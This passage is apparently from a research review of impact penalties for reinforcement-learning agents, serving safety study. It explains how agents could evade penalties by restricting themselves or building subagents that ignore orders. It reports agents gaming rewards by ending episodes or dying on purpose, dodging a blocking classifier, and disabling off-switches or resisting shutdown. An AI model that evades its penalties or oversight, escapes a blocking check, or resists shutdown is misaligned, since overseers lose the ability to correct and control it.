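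The formulas above are a reconstruction from the distances that Armstrong states. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the blue button, they give:

| Option | Discounted reward | Penalty before weighting | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.17 | 0.60 | −0.44 | −0.13 |
| Long route | 0.00003 | 0.42 | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Block the downward move, then take the short route | 0.17 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
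| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the robot does best by staying where it is. At λ = 0.5, blocking its own move is the only option that beats doing nothing. For these totals, we follow Armstrong and add up the penalties without discounting them by time step. If we discount them as well, the penalties shrink, but blocking still scores higher than either route without it.

The robot never planned to go to the red button and had no use for the move it gives up. It gives up the move only because the penalty counts what the robot could have done with it.

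The size of the incentive depends on γ. A permanent block incurs a smaller penalty than the short route only if 3γ⁷ is smaller than 2γ³, which requires γ below about 0.90. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.08 for the short route and 0.93 for a permanent block, because a patient robot loses a lot of attainable utility when it gives up a goal seven steps away. A temporary block incurs a smaller penalty than a permanent one, because the robot could still reach the red button once the block expired, but at γ = 0.99 even a block just long enough to cover the walk would reduce its total penalty very little.

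Other baselines can reduce the penalty for self-restriction even further. Only the robot moves on this grid, so under both the starting-state and the initial inaction baseline, the comparison robot is always 7 steps from the red button. A robot that walks the short route is penalized at every step on which it is closer than that. At γ = 0.8, these penalties total 1.04 without discounting by time step. If the robot could ensure that it always needed exactly 7 turns to reach the red button, it would receive no penalty for either the restriction or the walk, whatever the discount factor.

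### Where the inconsistency comes from

In his follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong concludes that the inconsistency arises because measures like AUP are calculated as if the agent will choose the best possible actions for each auxiliary goal. He rejects the other explanation he considers, that it arises because the stepwise inaction baseline resets every turn. If a deviation measure depends only on the actual state and the baseline state, it is an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to limit its own choices. A measure such as AUP also depends on the set of actions available to the agent, so removing an action changes the penalty even when everything else stays the same.

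Rohin Shah explained the inconsistency differently in his review of the first post for the Alignment Newsletter. An AUP agent's reward normally depends only on states and actions, and such agents are consistent over time. In the example, the penalty also depends on a restriction that is not part of the formal description of the environment. If the description of each state includes whether the downward move is available, the inconsistency disappears. The reward then depends on whether the agent has restricted itself, which Shah thought a designer would not want.

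Armstrong's follow-up reaches much the same conclusion. A robot that can't go down is practically identical to a robot in a state where going down has the same effect as doing nothing. Under the second description, the robot is formally consistent, but it still steers its future self into a state with fewer options. The dispute is mostly about what to call this behaviour, because both descriptions predict it.

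Turner agreed that other baselines can also produce the behaviour. He thought that solving the problem without bringing back interference or offsetting would get researchers much closer to dealing with subagents. But he did not think the behaviour was always harmful. An agent that has to become more capable to finish its task might limit itself to a narrow, specialised increase in power, which a designer could welcome.

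A reader of *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* suggested having something outside the agent compute the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. In the two-button grid, blocking the downward move would then not lower the penalty, and the robot would receive the full 0.60 for the short route. The same reader noted that if the agent can convince the outside calculator that its abilities have changed, it might also convince it that it will never take a high-penalty action. Another problem follows from Shah's point, because some losses of ability are real effects on the world. A robot that breaks its own legs should probably not receive a penalty computed as if it could still walk, so the calculator needs a rule for which losses to ignore.

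### Building a second agent

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes the general form of the loophole, in which an agent can evade a penalty on its potential actions by restricting those actions. The agent can still get the results it would otherwise give up by building another agent, called a subagent, to do the work while it keeps its own abilities within the permitted range.

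Armstrong's first example, in the *Appendix* to the sequence, shows what could go wrong. A robot has to walk down a very long corridor to a blue button. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting, so the penalty responds to any change in the robot's distance from a teleporter.

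With a large enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter, as the designer intended. But if it can build a subagent from nearby parts, it can do so while remaining two moves away. The subagent then walks into a teleporter, gains the power that the penalty was supposed to prevent, and teleports to the blue button. The robot does better this way whenever building the subagent is sufficiently faster than walking down the corridor.

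### Subagents under the stepwise inaction baseline

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent can use a subagent to avoid the penalty, whichever deviation measure is used. If the agent's last action was a no-op, the actual state and the baseline state are the same, so any measure of the difference between them is zero. An agent that has built a subagent can therefore idle forever and incur no penalty, whatever the subagent does. This assumes a deterministic environment. If there are random events, the penalty partly measures differences due to chance.

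The agent could still be penalized for building the subagent, but Armstrong shows how it might avoid that as well. It assembles the subagent beside itself, programs it to stay still for its first two turns and attaches its legs last. At every stage, the quickest way for the agent to reach the red button is to walk there itself, and the motionless subagent can't get in its way. The attainable utility never changes, so the penalty stays at zero, even though the subagent can do anything once the two turns are over.

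Inaction rollouts weaken this result considerably. A commenter on the post pointed out that a subagent is a delayed effect that a one-step comparison misses. A rollout that simulates the agent idling after it has built the subagent also simulates what the subagent does. Armstrong first believed that the subagent could still avoid the penalty by behaving well in the simulation and acting freely in reality. After a reader found a flaw in the argument, Armstrong limited it to rollouts in which the simulated agent acts differently from the real one. If both agents idle, the subagent cannot tell the simulation from reality.

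The commenter concluded that building a subagent does not avoid the penalty. The designer could choose auxiliary goals that any active subagent would affect, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. Armstrong replied that the penalty for building a subagent must also be larger than the penalty for other ways of doing the task. A capable subagent can control its effects on the auxiliary goals very precisely, so building one might incur a smaller penalty than any safe and useful action. The commenter accepted that this comparison matters and gave a reason why building a subagent might incur the smaller penalty. Rollouts can repeatedly penalize an agent for actions such as steering on a winding road, and an agent that hands over the driving and then idles avoids those penalties.

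The length of the rollout matters too, although neither of them discusses it. If the penalty compares the two futures at a single step, nine steps ahead, the agent can program the subagent to stay idle until after that step and not to interfere if the agent pursues an auxiliary goal. The comparison then shows no difference. Waiting ten steps reduces the agent's task reward by about 10 per cent at γ = 0.99, which may be much less than the penalty it avoids. A discounted sum over all future steps would count the subagent's later effects, but with less weight.

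### Subagents under the initial inaction baseline

An agent can't reset the initial inaction baseline by idling, because the comparison world doesn't depend on the agent's past actions. With this baseline, whether the penalty works depends on what the deviation measure refers to.

Armstrong calls a measure indexical if it refers to the agent itself, as relative reachability and attainable utility do. The broad variables he and Levinstein proposed, such as air pressure and stock prices, form a non-indexical measure. Such a measure counts a change in air pressure in full whether the agent, its subagent or a machine built by the subagent caused it, so the agent gains nothing by building a subagent.

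Indexical measures give different results for gains and losses of ability. For gains, Armstrong uses another grid, in which the agent starts eight moves from a red button and incurs a penalty whenever it could reach that button in fewer. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so with a high λ the agent takes a detour of 28 turns. A subagent can take the direct route in 9 turns, so building one is faster than the detour if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. With five turns of construction and γ = 0.99, the blue button is worth 0.87 through the subagent and 0.75 by the detour.

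The subagent can walk past the red button without penalty because the penalty depends on how soon the agent itself could get there, and the agent is still eight moves away. This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent, because if it could order the subagent onto the red button, its own attainable utility would rise and it would be penalised. The penalty therefore favours a subagent that ignores the agent's orders, which few designers would want.

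Adding the subagent's abilities to the measure would close the gap, but that requires defining what a subagent is. Armstrong compares a subagent to a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button. The boulder can't turn towards the button because of its momentum, and the subagent can't because of its program. It is hard to say why the measure should include what the subagent could have done but not what the boulder could have done.

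The penalty still partly restricts the subagent. If the subagent pressed the red button, the agent would reach its auxiliary goal just by waiting, so the agent's attainable utility would rise as the subagent approached the button. But the penalty now discourages achieving the auxiliary goal rather than gaining the ability to achieve it. This is a serious loss for AUP because its auxiliary goals can be random, and a subagent could acquire a great deal of power without achieving any of them.

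For losses, the penalty survives. Let V_agent be the best result for some goal if only the agent pursues it and the subagent follows its program, and let V_pair be the best result if both pursue it. Two agents that cooperate can do at least as well as one, so

V_pair ≥ V_agent.

The pair can therefore never have lost more ability than the agent has, so limiting the agent's losses also limits the pair's. Limiting the agent's gains does not limit the pair's, because the same inequality means the pair may have gained far more than the agent alone.

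Armstrong illustrates this with a subagent that has no legs. The red button is 15 moves from the agent, and the measure penalizes the agent for becoming less able to reach it. If the agent gives its own legs to a subagent that ignores its orders, its attainable utility falls from γ¹⁵ to zero, a loss of 0.86 at γ = 0.99. It can avoid this loss by building an obedient subagent that it can order to press the button. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) similarly predicts that, when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, a penalty that preserves an agent's flexibility should lead it to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect.

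AUP counts both gains and losses, so the agent has to keep its attainable utility close to the baseline. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash but carries a bank card. In the grid where the agent starts eight moves from the red button, it could give its legs to a subagent that promises to press the button exactly eight turns after the agent asks. The agent's attainable utility stays at γ⁸, and it never asks. In the extreme case, a powerful subagent keeps the original agent in a box and promises to obey certain orders that the agent will never give.

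The following table gives Armstrong's overall results, with the stepwise column referring to a one-step comparison.

| Deviation measure | Stepwise inaction baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Broad variables (non-indexical) | Subagent defeats the penalty | Penalty holds |
| Relative reachability (losses only) | Subagent defeats the penalty | Penalty holds |
| AUP (gains and losses) | Subagent defeats the penalty | Subagent mostly defeats the penalty |

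*Subagents and impact measures* concludes that the loophole undermines the purpose of AUP more than the purpose of relative reachability. AUP was meant to limit an agent's power, and a subagent mainly neutralises the penalty on gains. Relative reachability was meant to keep many states within reach, and an agent with a subagent can still reach them. However, "penalty holds" means only that a subagent doesn't help the agent evade the penalty. The initial inaction baseline still rewards offsetting.

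Naiff and Goel accept these results in their review and say the loophole has two conditions. The agent must not control the subagent once it begins to act, and creating the subagent must not incur a large penalty. They consider these weak constraints that would not stop an agent from gaining power.

### Attempts to close the loophole

Turner called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main open challenge for impact measures. In 2020 he proposed a version of AUP that replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task reward and penalizes only increases in the agent's ability to earn it. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to do better at its task. The agent could hide new power from a measure based on an unrelated goal, but if it built a subagent that limited the agent's ability to earn task reward, that would defeat the purpose of building the subagent.

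Armstrong found a way around this version too. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build the subagent. It programs the subagent to restrain the agent for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start on the task at once if construction finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn are then equally valuable for the task, so the measure registers no gain from building. Once the subagent exists, the agent idles and incurs no penalty. Turner broadly agreed that an agent can undermine AUP if it can restrict its own future actions at will, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do so.

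Krakovna had a different objection to the proposal. She argued that if an AI system's job is to design viruses in a laboratory, a penalty on its ability to do that job would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, but not from letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, unless the pandemic helped it design more viruses. A penalty that measures only power can miss the side effects it was originally supposed to prevent.

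Another possible fix is to penalize any state in which the goal is easy to achieve, without comparing the agent's prospects to those under inaction. A commenter under *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at that goal. The comparison with inaction prevents this, but it also creates the loophole, because the formula treats both subagents and humans as part of the environment.

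Researchers still build on AUP. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines a version of it with four other terms, including deference to people and keeping the off-switch accessible. The terms are weighted so that a lower-ranked one can't outweigh a higher-ranked one. If an agent evaded the low-impact term, the other terms would still apply. Overman and Bayati replace AUP's attainable values with arbitrary scoring functions. By Armstrong's argument, an agent could still lower the penalty by restricting itself if such a function scored what the agent is able to do, but not if it scored only the outcome of an action.

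### Evidence from trained agents

Armstrong worked out all of these examples on paper. In a 2020 discussion of his own proposal, Turner suggested that implementing Armstrong's grid would be a good project for someone new to AI safety, and Krakovna believed that Armstrong was already working on it. No published results seem to have followed, so it remains unknown whether an agent that learns by trial and error would discover self-restriction or build a subagent to lower its penalty. Armstrong's agents know the effects of every action in advance, whereas a learning agent would have to find by chance a long sequence of construction steps that brings a benefit only at the end.

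The closest worked example is in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), though its safety mechanism corrects the agent's reward for a button press instead of penalizing side effects. The agent runs a car factory, and people can press the button to change what the factory should produce. The agent can also build a second assembly line controlled by a subagent, which either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. An agent with only part of the safety mechanism is indifferent to building the line that can't be stopped, and the full mechanism removes that option.

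Training agents to use subagents is now practical. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents to delegate parts of a task and tests a bonus for delegating to subagents that succeed. Its comparisons measure how often the agents complete their tasks, so they don't show what the agents would delegate if a side-effect penalty applied only to their own actions.

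## Ending the episode: self-destruction and resistance to shutdown

An agent that restricts itself gives up some of its options, and in some environments it can give up all of them at once by ending the episode, for example by driving off a ledge or deleting its own program. This benefits the agent when it faces an unavoidable penalty at every step, because the penalties stop when the episode ends. Some penalties have the opposite fault. They don't penalize an agent for disabling its off-switch, and under one baseline the agent even incurs a penalty for letting people switch it off.

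### When quitting pays

Suppose, for illustration, that the episode ends with a reward of 10 after 30 steps, and that the agent incurs a penalty of 0.2 at each step whatever it does. The agent can also end the episode immediately, for a return of 0.

| γ | Reward, discounted | Penalties, discounted | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 3.1 | −1.0 |
| 0.97 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

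At γ = 0.95, the agent quits. Discounting shrinks the reward more than the penalties, because the reward comes at the end and the penalties start immediately. In general, an agent that pays c per step for a reward r that is n steps away does better to quit if

γⁿ < c ÷ [c + r(1 − γ)].

With these numbers, the agent quits if the reward is more than 24 steps away at γ = 0.95, more than 40 steps away at γ = 0.99, and more than 50 steps away without discounting. Less discounting therefore makes quitting less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the agent quits, it does so early, because each step it completes brings the reward closer.

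An agent that continues the task still has a reason to rush. At γ = 0.99, a shortcut that saves ten of the thirty steps is worth about 2.3, and two thirds of that comes from avoided penalties. A penalty meant to make the agent careful can therefore lead it to accept more damage to finish sooner.

Under the starting-state baseline, such a penalty can come from outside events, like rain on the floor. An unavoidable penalty doesn't affect the agent's choices if they all lead to episodes of the same length, but quitting shortens the episode, so it reduces the total penalty. Under the initial inaction baseline, the penalty comes from the agent's own irreversible changes. If the agent accidentally breaks a vase in its first step, it receives a penalty for the vase at every later step, and it can stop these penalties only by quitting.

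Switching off can be preferable to offsetting. If the agent that rescued the vase from the belt switches itself off right afterwards, it incurs an even smaller penalty than it would by then breaking the vase, and the vase stays whole. But an agent that has left a door open could escape the later penalties in the same way, and the door would stay open.

How the agent ends the episode also matters. If penalties stop with the episode, the agent is penalized at most once for any damage it does by destroying itself. At γ = 0.95, a robot in the example above would accept a final penalty of up to 1.0 to avoid the remaining steps, so it might blow itself up rather than take longer to reach a harmless shutdown.

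### What the final state costs

Whether the agent quits depends on how the designer penalizes the final state. The table shows three ways to do this for the same example. Each applies both when the agent quits and when it finishes the task.

| Treatment of the final state | Quit, γ = 0.99 | Carry on, γ = 0.99 | Quit, γ = 0.95 | Carry on, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further penalty | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | −1.0 |
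| Penalty of 0.2 per step continues forever | −20.0 | −12.6 | −4.0 | −1.9 |
| One-time charge of 2 | −2.0 | 0.7 | −2.0 | −1.4 |

If the comparison with the baseline continues after the episode ends, the agent incurs the same penalties whether it quits or not. Continuing is therefore better than quitting at any discount factor, by exactly the discounted value of the reward. A one-time penalty works only if it is large enough, at least 1.27 when γ = 0.95.

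A program can extend the comparison past the end of the episode without continuing to run. If the world stays as it is after the end, the program can add all later penalties to the last step as a single sum, γλd ÷ (1 − γ). The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues (2020) does something similar by making the auxiliary reward in a terminal state equal to what the agent would collect by staying there forever.

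However, continuing the comparison after the episode ends can cause problems for measures of what the agent could still achieve. An agent that no longer operates can't reach any new state. If the agent in the comparison world is still running, relative reachability comes close to its maximum of 1 after the end, and at γ = 0.99 the total penalty approaches 100λ. The agent would incur this penalty for finishing its task as well as for quitting, so with a task reward of 1 it would finish only if λ were below about 0.01. It would also have a strong reason to prevent people from switching it off. A count of broken vases doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the agent can still do.

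### AUP's charge for ending the episode

AUP applies a one-time penalty, which follows from its formula. Once the episode ends, the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so every attainable utility is zero. The change in attainable utility is then the whole value the agent would have had after a no-op. AUP divides this change by that value, so the penalty is exactly 1 before weighting, whichever auxiliary goals the designer chose.

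In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the episode and earns a reward of 1. The agent therefore receives

1 − λ

for finishing. If λ is above 1, this is negative, and the agent never finishes because it can stay where it is for nothing. The discount factor makes no difference, since the reward and the charge fall on the same step and shrink together. For a goal reward of r, the limit is λ = r.

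The penalty for ending the episode also matters below this limit. At the default λ of 0.67, it leaves finishing worth only 0.33, so the agent gives up a task whose other penalties would total more than that. AUP also can't distinguish an agent that has finished from one that has driven off a ledge, because neither can still pursue its auxiliary goals. A designer could let the episode continue after the agent gets its reward, as in Turner and colleagues' test with the vase on the belt.

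### Why a free no-op removes most reasons to quit

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the no-op never incurs a penalty, so an agent can idle when every other plan scores worse. If the final state has no penalty either, idling and ending the episode are equally good, and small learning errors may determine which one the agent chooses. AUP penalizes the final state, which makes idling strictly better.

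There are two exceptions:

- Designers sometimes make every step cost a little so that the agent hurries. At γ = 0.996, a cost of 0.003 per step adds up to 0.75 over an endless episode. This is more than the 0.67 that AUP charges for quitting at its default settings, so an agent that can't complete its task does better to quit.
- If doing nothing would itself end the episode, the agent can quit for free by idling. A robot that is rolling towards a ledge incurs no AUP penalty for going over it, because the baseline robot goes over it too.

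The other two baselines don't offer the same protection, because they can penalize an idle agent.

### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the underlying theory with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities in AIXI's model of the world may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting. They prove that an agent that maximizes its expected return treats death exactly like a state with a reward of zero forever, even though nobody has assigned death a value.

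If all rewards are zero or positive, a version of the agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. A designer who shifts the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best. In an endless episode, a constant k adds k ÷ (1 − γ) to every plan's return, so their order stays the same. But a plan that ends the episode receives the constant for fewer steps, so the order can change. A side-effect penalty lowers rewards in a similar way. Most steps of a task give no reward, so subtracting λd makes the reward for those steps negative. The theorem about suicide doesn't apply directly, because a later task reward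 can still make up for the penalties, as it does in the first example at γ = 0.99.

The designer could add a bonus at every step to compensate for the penalty. In that example, with γ = 0.95, a bonus of more than about 0.06 per step stops the agent from quitting. But if the bonus is above 0.70, the agent does better by putting off its task forever and collecting the bonus. At γ = 0.99, this happens above 0.30. The safe range therefore depends on the discount factor, the task reward and the size of the penalty, which the designer may not know in advance.

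Martin and colleagues suggest that a wish to die could be useful, because an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could threaten people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

Their results also raise the question of whether an agent would learn that it can quit. AIXI lives only once and can't learn from its own death. The longer it survives, the more confident it becomes that its current course is safe, even if it runs a real risk of dying at every step. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, the training program restarts the environment after each episode, so the agent can end thousands of episodes and learn what ending them is worth.

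### Agents that learned to end episodes

The best evidence that trained agents do this comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines methods that train a classifier to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's and reward the agent more when it resembles the expert. These methods implicitly give the final state a reward of zero. Early in training, the classifier easily recognizes the agent, so the rewards tend to be negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end the episode early to avoid further negative rewards instead of imitating the expert.

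A reward that is always positive causes the opposite behavior. In an example from the same paper, the expert reaches a goal in two steps, but an agent can step back after the first step and repeat it before finishing. At γ = 0.99, this detour lowers the agent's return only if the reward for the first step is less than about a fiftieth of the reward for reaching the goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects "termination bias" and "survival bias".

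*DERAIL* (2020) tests learning algorithms for this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. In one version every step earns +1, so the agent should keep going. In the other every step earns −1, so it should end the episode. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to end episodes fails the first version and does well on the second only because of that tendency.

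Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by giving the final state its own reward, which the agent in effect keeps receiving after the episode ends. This is the same idea as continuing the comparison with the baseline. They also tried adding the later rewards to the last step as a single sum, but this made training much less stable. A side-effect penalty that uses such a sum might also make training less stable, though nobody seems to have tested this.

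Turner and colleagues cite a more famous case of deliberate death, from the video game Road Runner. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to get killed at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they score more points than on the second. The researchers trained a classifier to block actions that would cost the agent a life on the first level. After 16 million frames of play, the agent got around it by moving to the top right corner of the screen and waiting there for its pursuer. The classifier had probably seen no similar deaths in training. This shows that an agent can discover deliberate death through random exploration. However, the agent died to earn more points, not to escape a penalty, and its score continued to count afterwards.

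No published experiment with a side-effect penalty seems to have shown an agent destroying itself. Agents had little opportunity to do so in the tests by Turner and colleagues and by Krakovna and colleagues, because outside the off-switch environment they could end an episode early only by completing their task. Self-destruction under a side-effect penalty is therefore still a prediction from the formulas, though the behavior of agents given other negative rewards supports it.

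### Losses, gains and the off-switch

An agent can also have a reason to keep itself running, even without a side-effect penalty, because it can't earn its task reward once it is switched off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. A penalty should therefore discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch without encouraging it to switch itself off.

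Under an inaction baseline, an agent that escapes shutdown only gains abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it. AUP therefore penalizes gains as well as losses.

Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues are consistent with this reasoning. Under the initial inaction baseline, their agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when the measure also counted gains. The result depends on what shutdown does in the environment, though. Krakovna and colleagues note that it doesn't hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

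The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the AUP agent with this baseline disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with this baseline left the switch alone under every penalty. They say this is because disabling the switch is probably irreversible, but the agents may also have left it alone because shutdown ended their penalties. Krakovna and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance, and a large weight would strengthen both motives. If ending the penalties was part of the motive, these agents came closer than any of the others to ending the episode deliberately.

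However, a measure that counts gains also penalizes an agent for preventing a shutdown that nobody wants. Suppose a robot's battery will run out at this step unless the robot plugs itself in, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot is running. At γ = 0.996, plugging in raises the value of that goal from 1 to 250. Dividing the increase by the value of the no-op gives a penalty of 249 before weighting, compared with about 1 for a robot that destroys itself while its battery is full.

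The robot can avoid this by charging early. If it plugs in while the battery would still last past the end of the inaction rollout, both simulated robots are still running when AUP compares them, so the penalty is small. This gap in the penalty is useful here, but it also lets an agent disable its off-switch one step early.

### Comparing with the current state

A commenter under Vika's post about baselines suggested comparing the result of each action with the current state of the world. In the example of the car approaching a red light, killing the pedestrian would then count as a larger change than braking. Turner replied that he liked this baseline a lot, but that it gives the agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could avoid being switched off, so allowing the shutdown counts as a large loss.

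The auxiliary goal from the battery example shows the difference. Suppose that people are about to switch the agent off and that it can still disable the switch. The unscaled penalties are roughly:

| Baseline and deviation measure | Accept shutdown | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, gains and losses | 0 | 250 |
| Current state, gains and losses | 250 | 0 |

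The current-state baseline reverses the incentive that AUP was designed to create. Counting only losses wouldn't help, because being switched off is a loss.

### A separate rule for shutdown

Nayebi controls shutdown with separate reward terms ranked above AUP. In each round, the agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The highest-ranked term gives +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other actions, so the agent can't gain by switching itself off to escape a lower-ranked penalty. The next term penalizes any change in the probability that the off-switch works. AUP ranks fourth of five and serves mainly to discourage irreversible actions. Because the agent can't observe the whole state, this version of AUP uses the agent's beliefs about the state.

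In the single-round version, the no-op leaves the world as it is, so the baseline is in effect the current state. If one of the auxiliary functions measures whether the agent still has power, AUP will penalize shutdown. The higher-ranked terms keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

Nayebi proves that an optimal agent in a single round waits for approval and preserves access to the switch. He extends the guarantee to many rounds on the condition that three safety margins, calculated from the weights of the terms, are each larger than

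2Mγ ÷ (1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task reward. This condition is very restrictive. One of the margins can't be larger than AUP's own weight, while M is more than four times that weight, because the three terms above AUP all have larger weights. It follows that γ must be below 1/9. At that value, a reward two steps away counts for about 1 per cent of its size, so the guarantee covers only extremely short-sighted agents. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this can't satisfy the condition, because larger weights for the higher-ranked terms also increase M.

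## What the gridworld experiments found

Experiments have tested only some of the incentives described so far. Most of the evidence comes from three gridworld studies, published between 2018 and 2020, in which researchers recorded unwanted behaviour separately from the agent's reward. They found interference, offsetting and disabled off-switches where the formulas predict them. In none of the studies could an agent gain much by timing its actions over long periods.

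### Twenty-four penalties on the same agent

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) combined each of the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measure. They ran unreachability and relative reachability both with discounting (γᵣ = 0.99) and without it (γᵣ = 1). For relative reachability and attainable utility, they tested one version that counts only losses and another that also counts gains. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because its values did not converge.

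The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state and updates it after each step. Each agent played 10,000 episodes. Its share of random actions fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero over the first 9,000 episodes and stayed there for the last 1,000. The agents started by assuming that no state could be reached from any other, and learned from experience which states they could reach. But they used a perfect model of the environment to work out what a no-op would have done.

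For every penalty in every environment, the researchers tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled them so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unwanted one. Choosing the weight this way makes failures more informative than successes. A high score shows only that some weight works, and a designer in the real world has no hidden score for finding it. A score of 0 means the unwanted behaviour persisted even at the best of the eight weights.

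In the sushi environment, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, because its two routes were equally long and it only sometimes took the one through the dish. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility lowered the score to 0. With either inaction baseline, agents with any of the penalties scored close to 1. Discounting and the treatment of gains made little difference here.

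The task with the vase on the belt showed clearer differences between the measures. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98, and every penalty with a starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline did well. With the initial inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability both scored 0, because the agents rescued the vase and then put it back. Agents with undiscounted measures that count only losses left the vase in safety. Contrary to the formula, agents with discounted attainable utility that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because the learned values had not converged.

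An agent without a penalty already does well in both of these environments, so they mainly test whether a penalty creates a new fault. The box environment tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every move. The shortest path requires pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer path requires pushing it sideways. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0. Relative reachability and attainable utility raised the score to nearly 1 with every baseline, but unreachability left it at 0. After pushing the box sideways, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box. It therefore can't restore the exact starting state on either path, so unreachability gives both the maximum penalty.

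Krakovna and colleagues also ran the off-switch environment, but only with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. With the starting-state baseline, no penalty led the agent to disable the switch. The results for the initial inaction baseline in all four environments were:

| Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, γᵣ = 0.99 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
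| Unreachability, γᵣ = 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, losses only, γᵣ = 0.99 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, losses only, γᵣ = 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains, γᵣ = 0.99 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains, γᵣ = 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only, γᵣ = 0.99 | Pass | Mixed | Pass | Fail |
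| Attainable utility, losses and gains, γᵣ = 0.99 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

No measure passed all four tests. None passed them all with the starting-state baseline either, since relative reachability and attainable utility fail with the sushi and unreachability fails with the box. Across the sushi, vase and box environments, Krakovna and colleagues rank undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline among the best penalties, along with relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise inaction baseline. In the off-switch environment, the agent disabled the switch under the same version of undiscounted relative reachability with which it had left the vase alone. The stepwise penalties might have passed all four tests, but the researchers' program could not run them in the off-switch environment.

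### AUP with one part changed at a time

Turner and colleagues tested the stepwise inaction baseline on five tasks, one of which involved an off-switch. The other four were to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, to avoid bumping into a human who paces back and forth, to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and to let a pallet slide past. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score fell by 2 if it caused the side effect.

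One version of AUP had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000 and one time in five after that. The other AUP agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment and took their auxiliary values from the learning agent. Each variant of the planning agent changed one part of AUP. The researchers also tested an ordinary Q-learning agent with no penalty and the original form of relative reachability, which used an initial inaction baseline and counted only losses.

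| Agent | Crate | Pacing human | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
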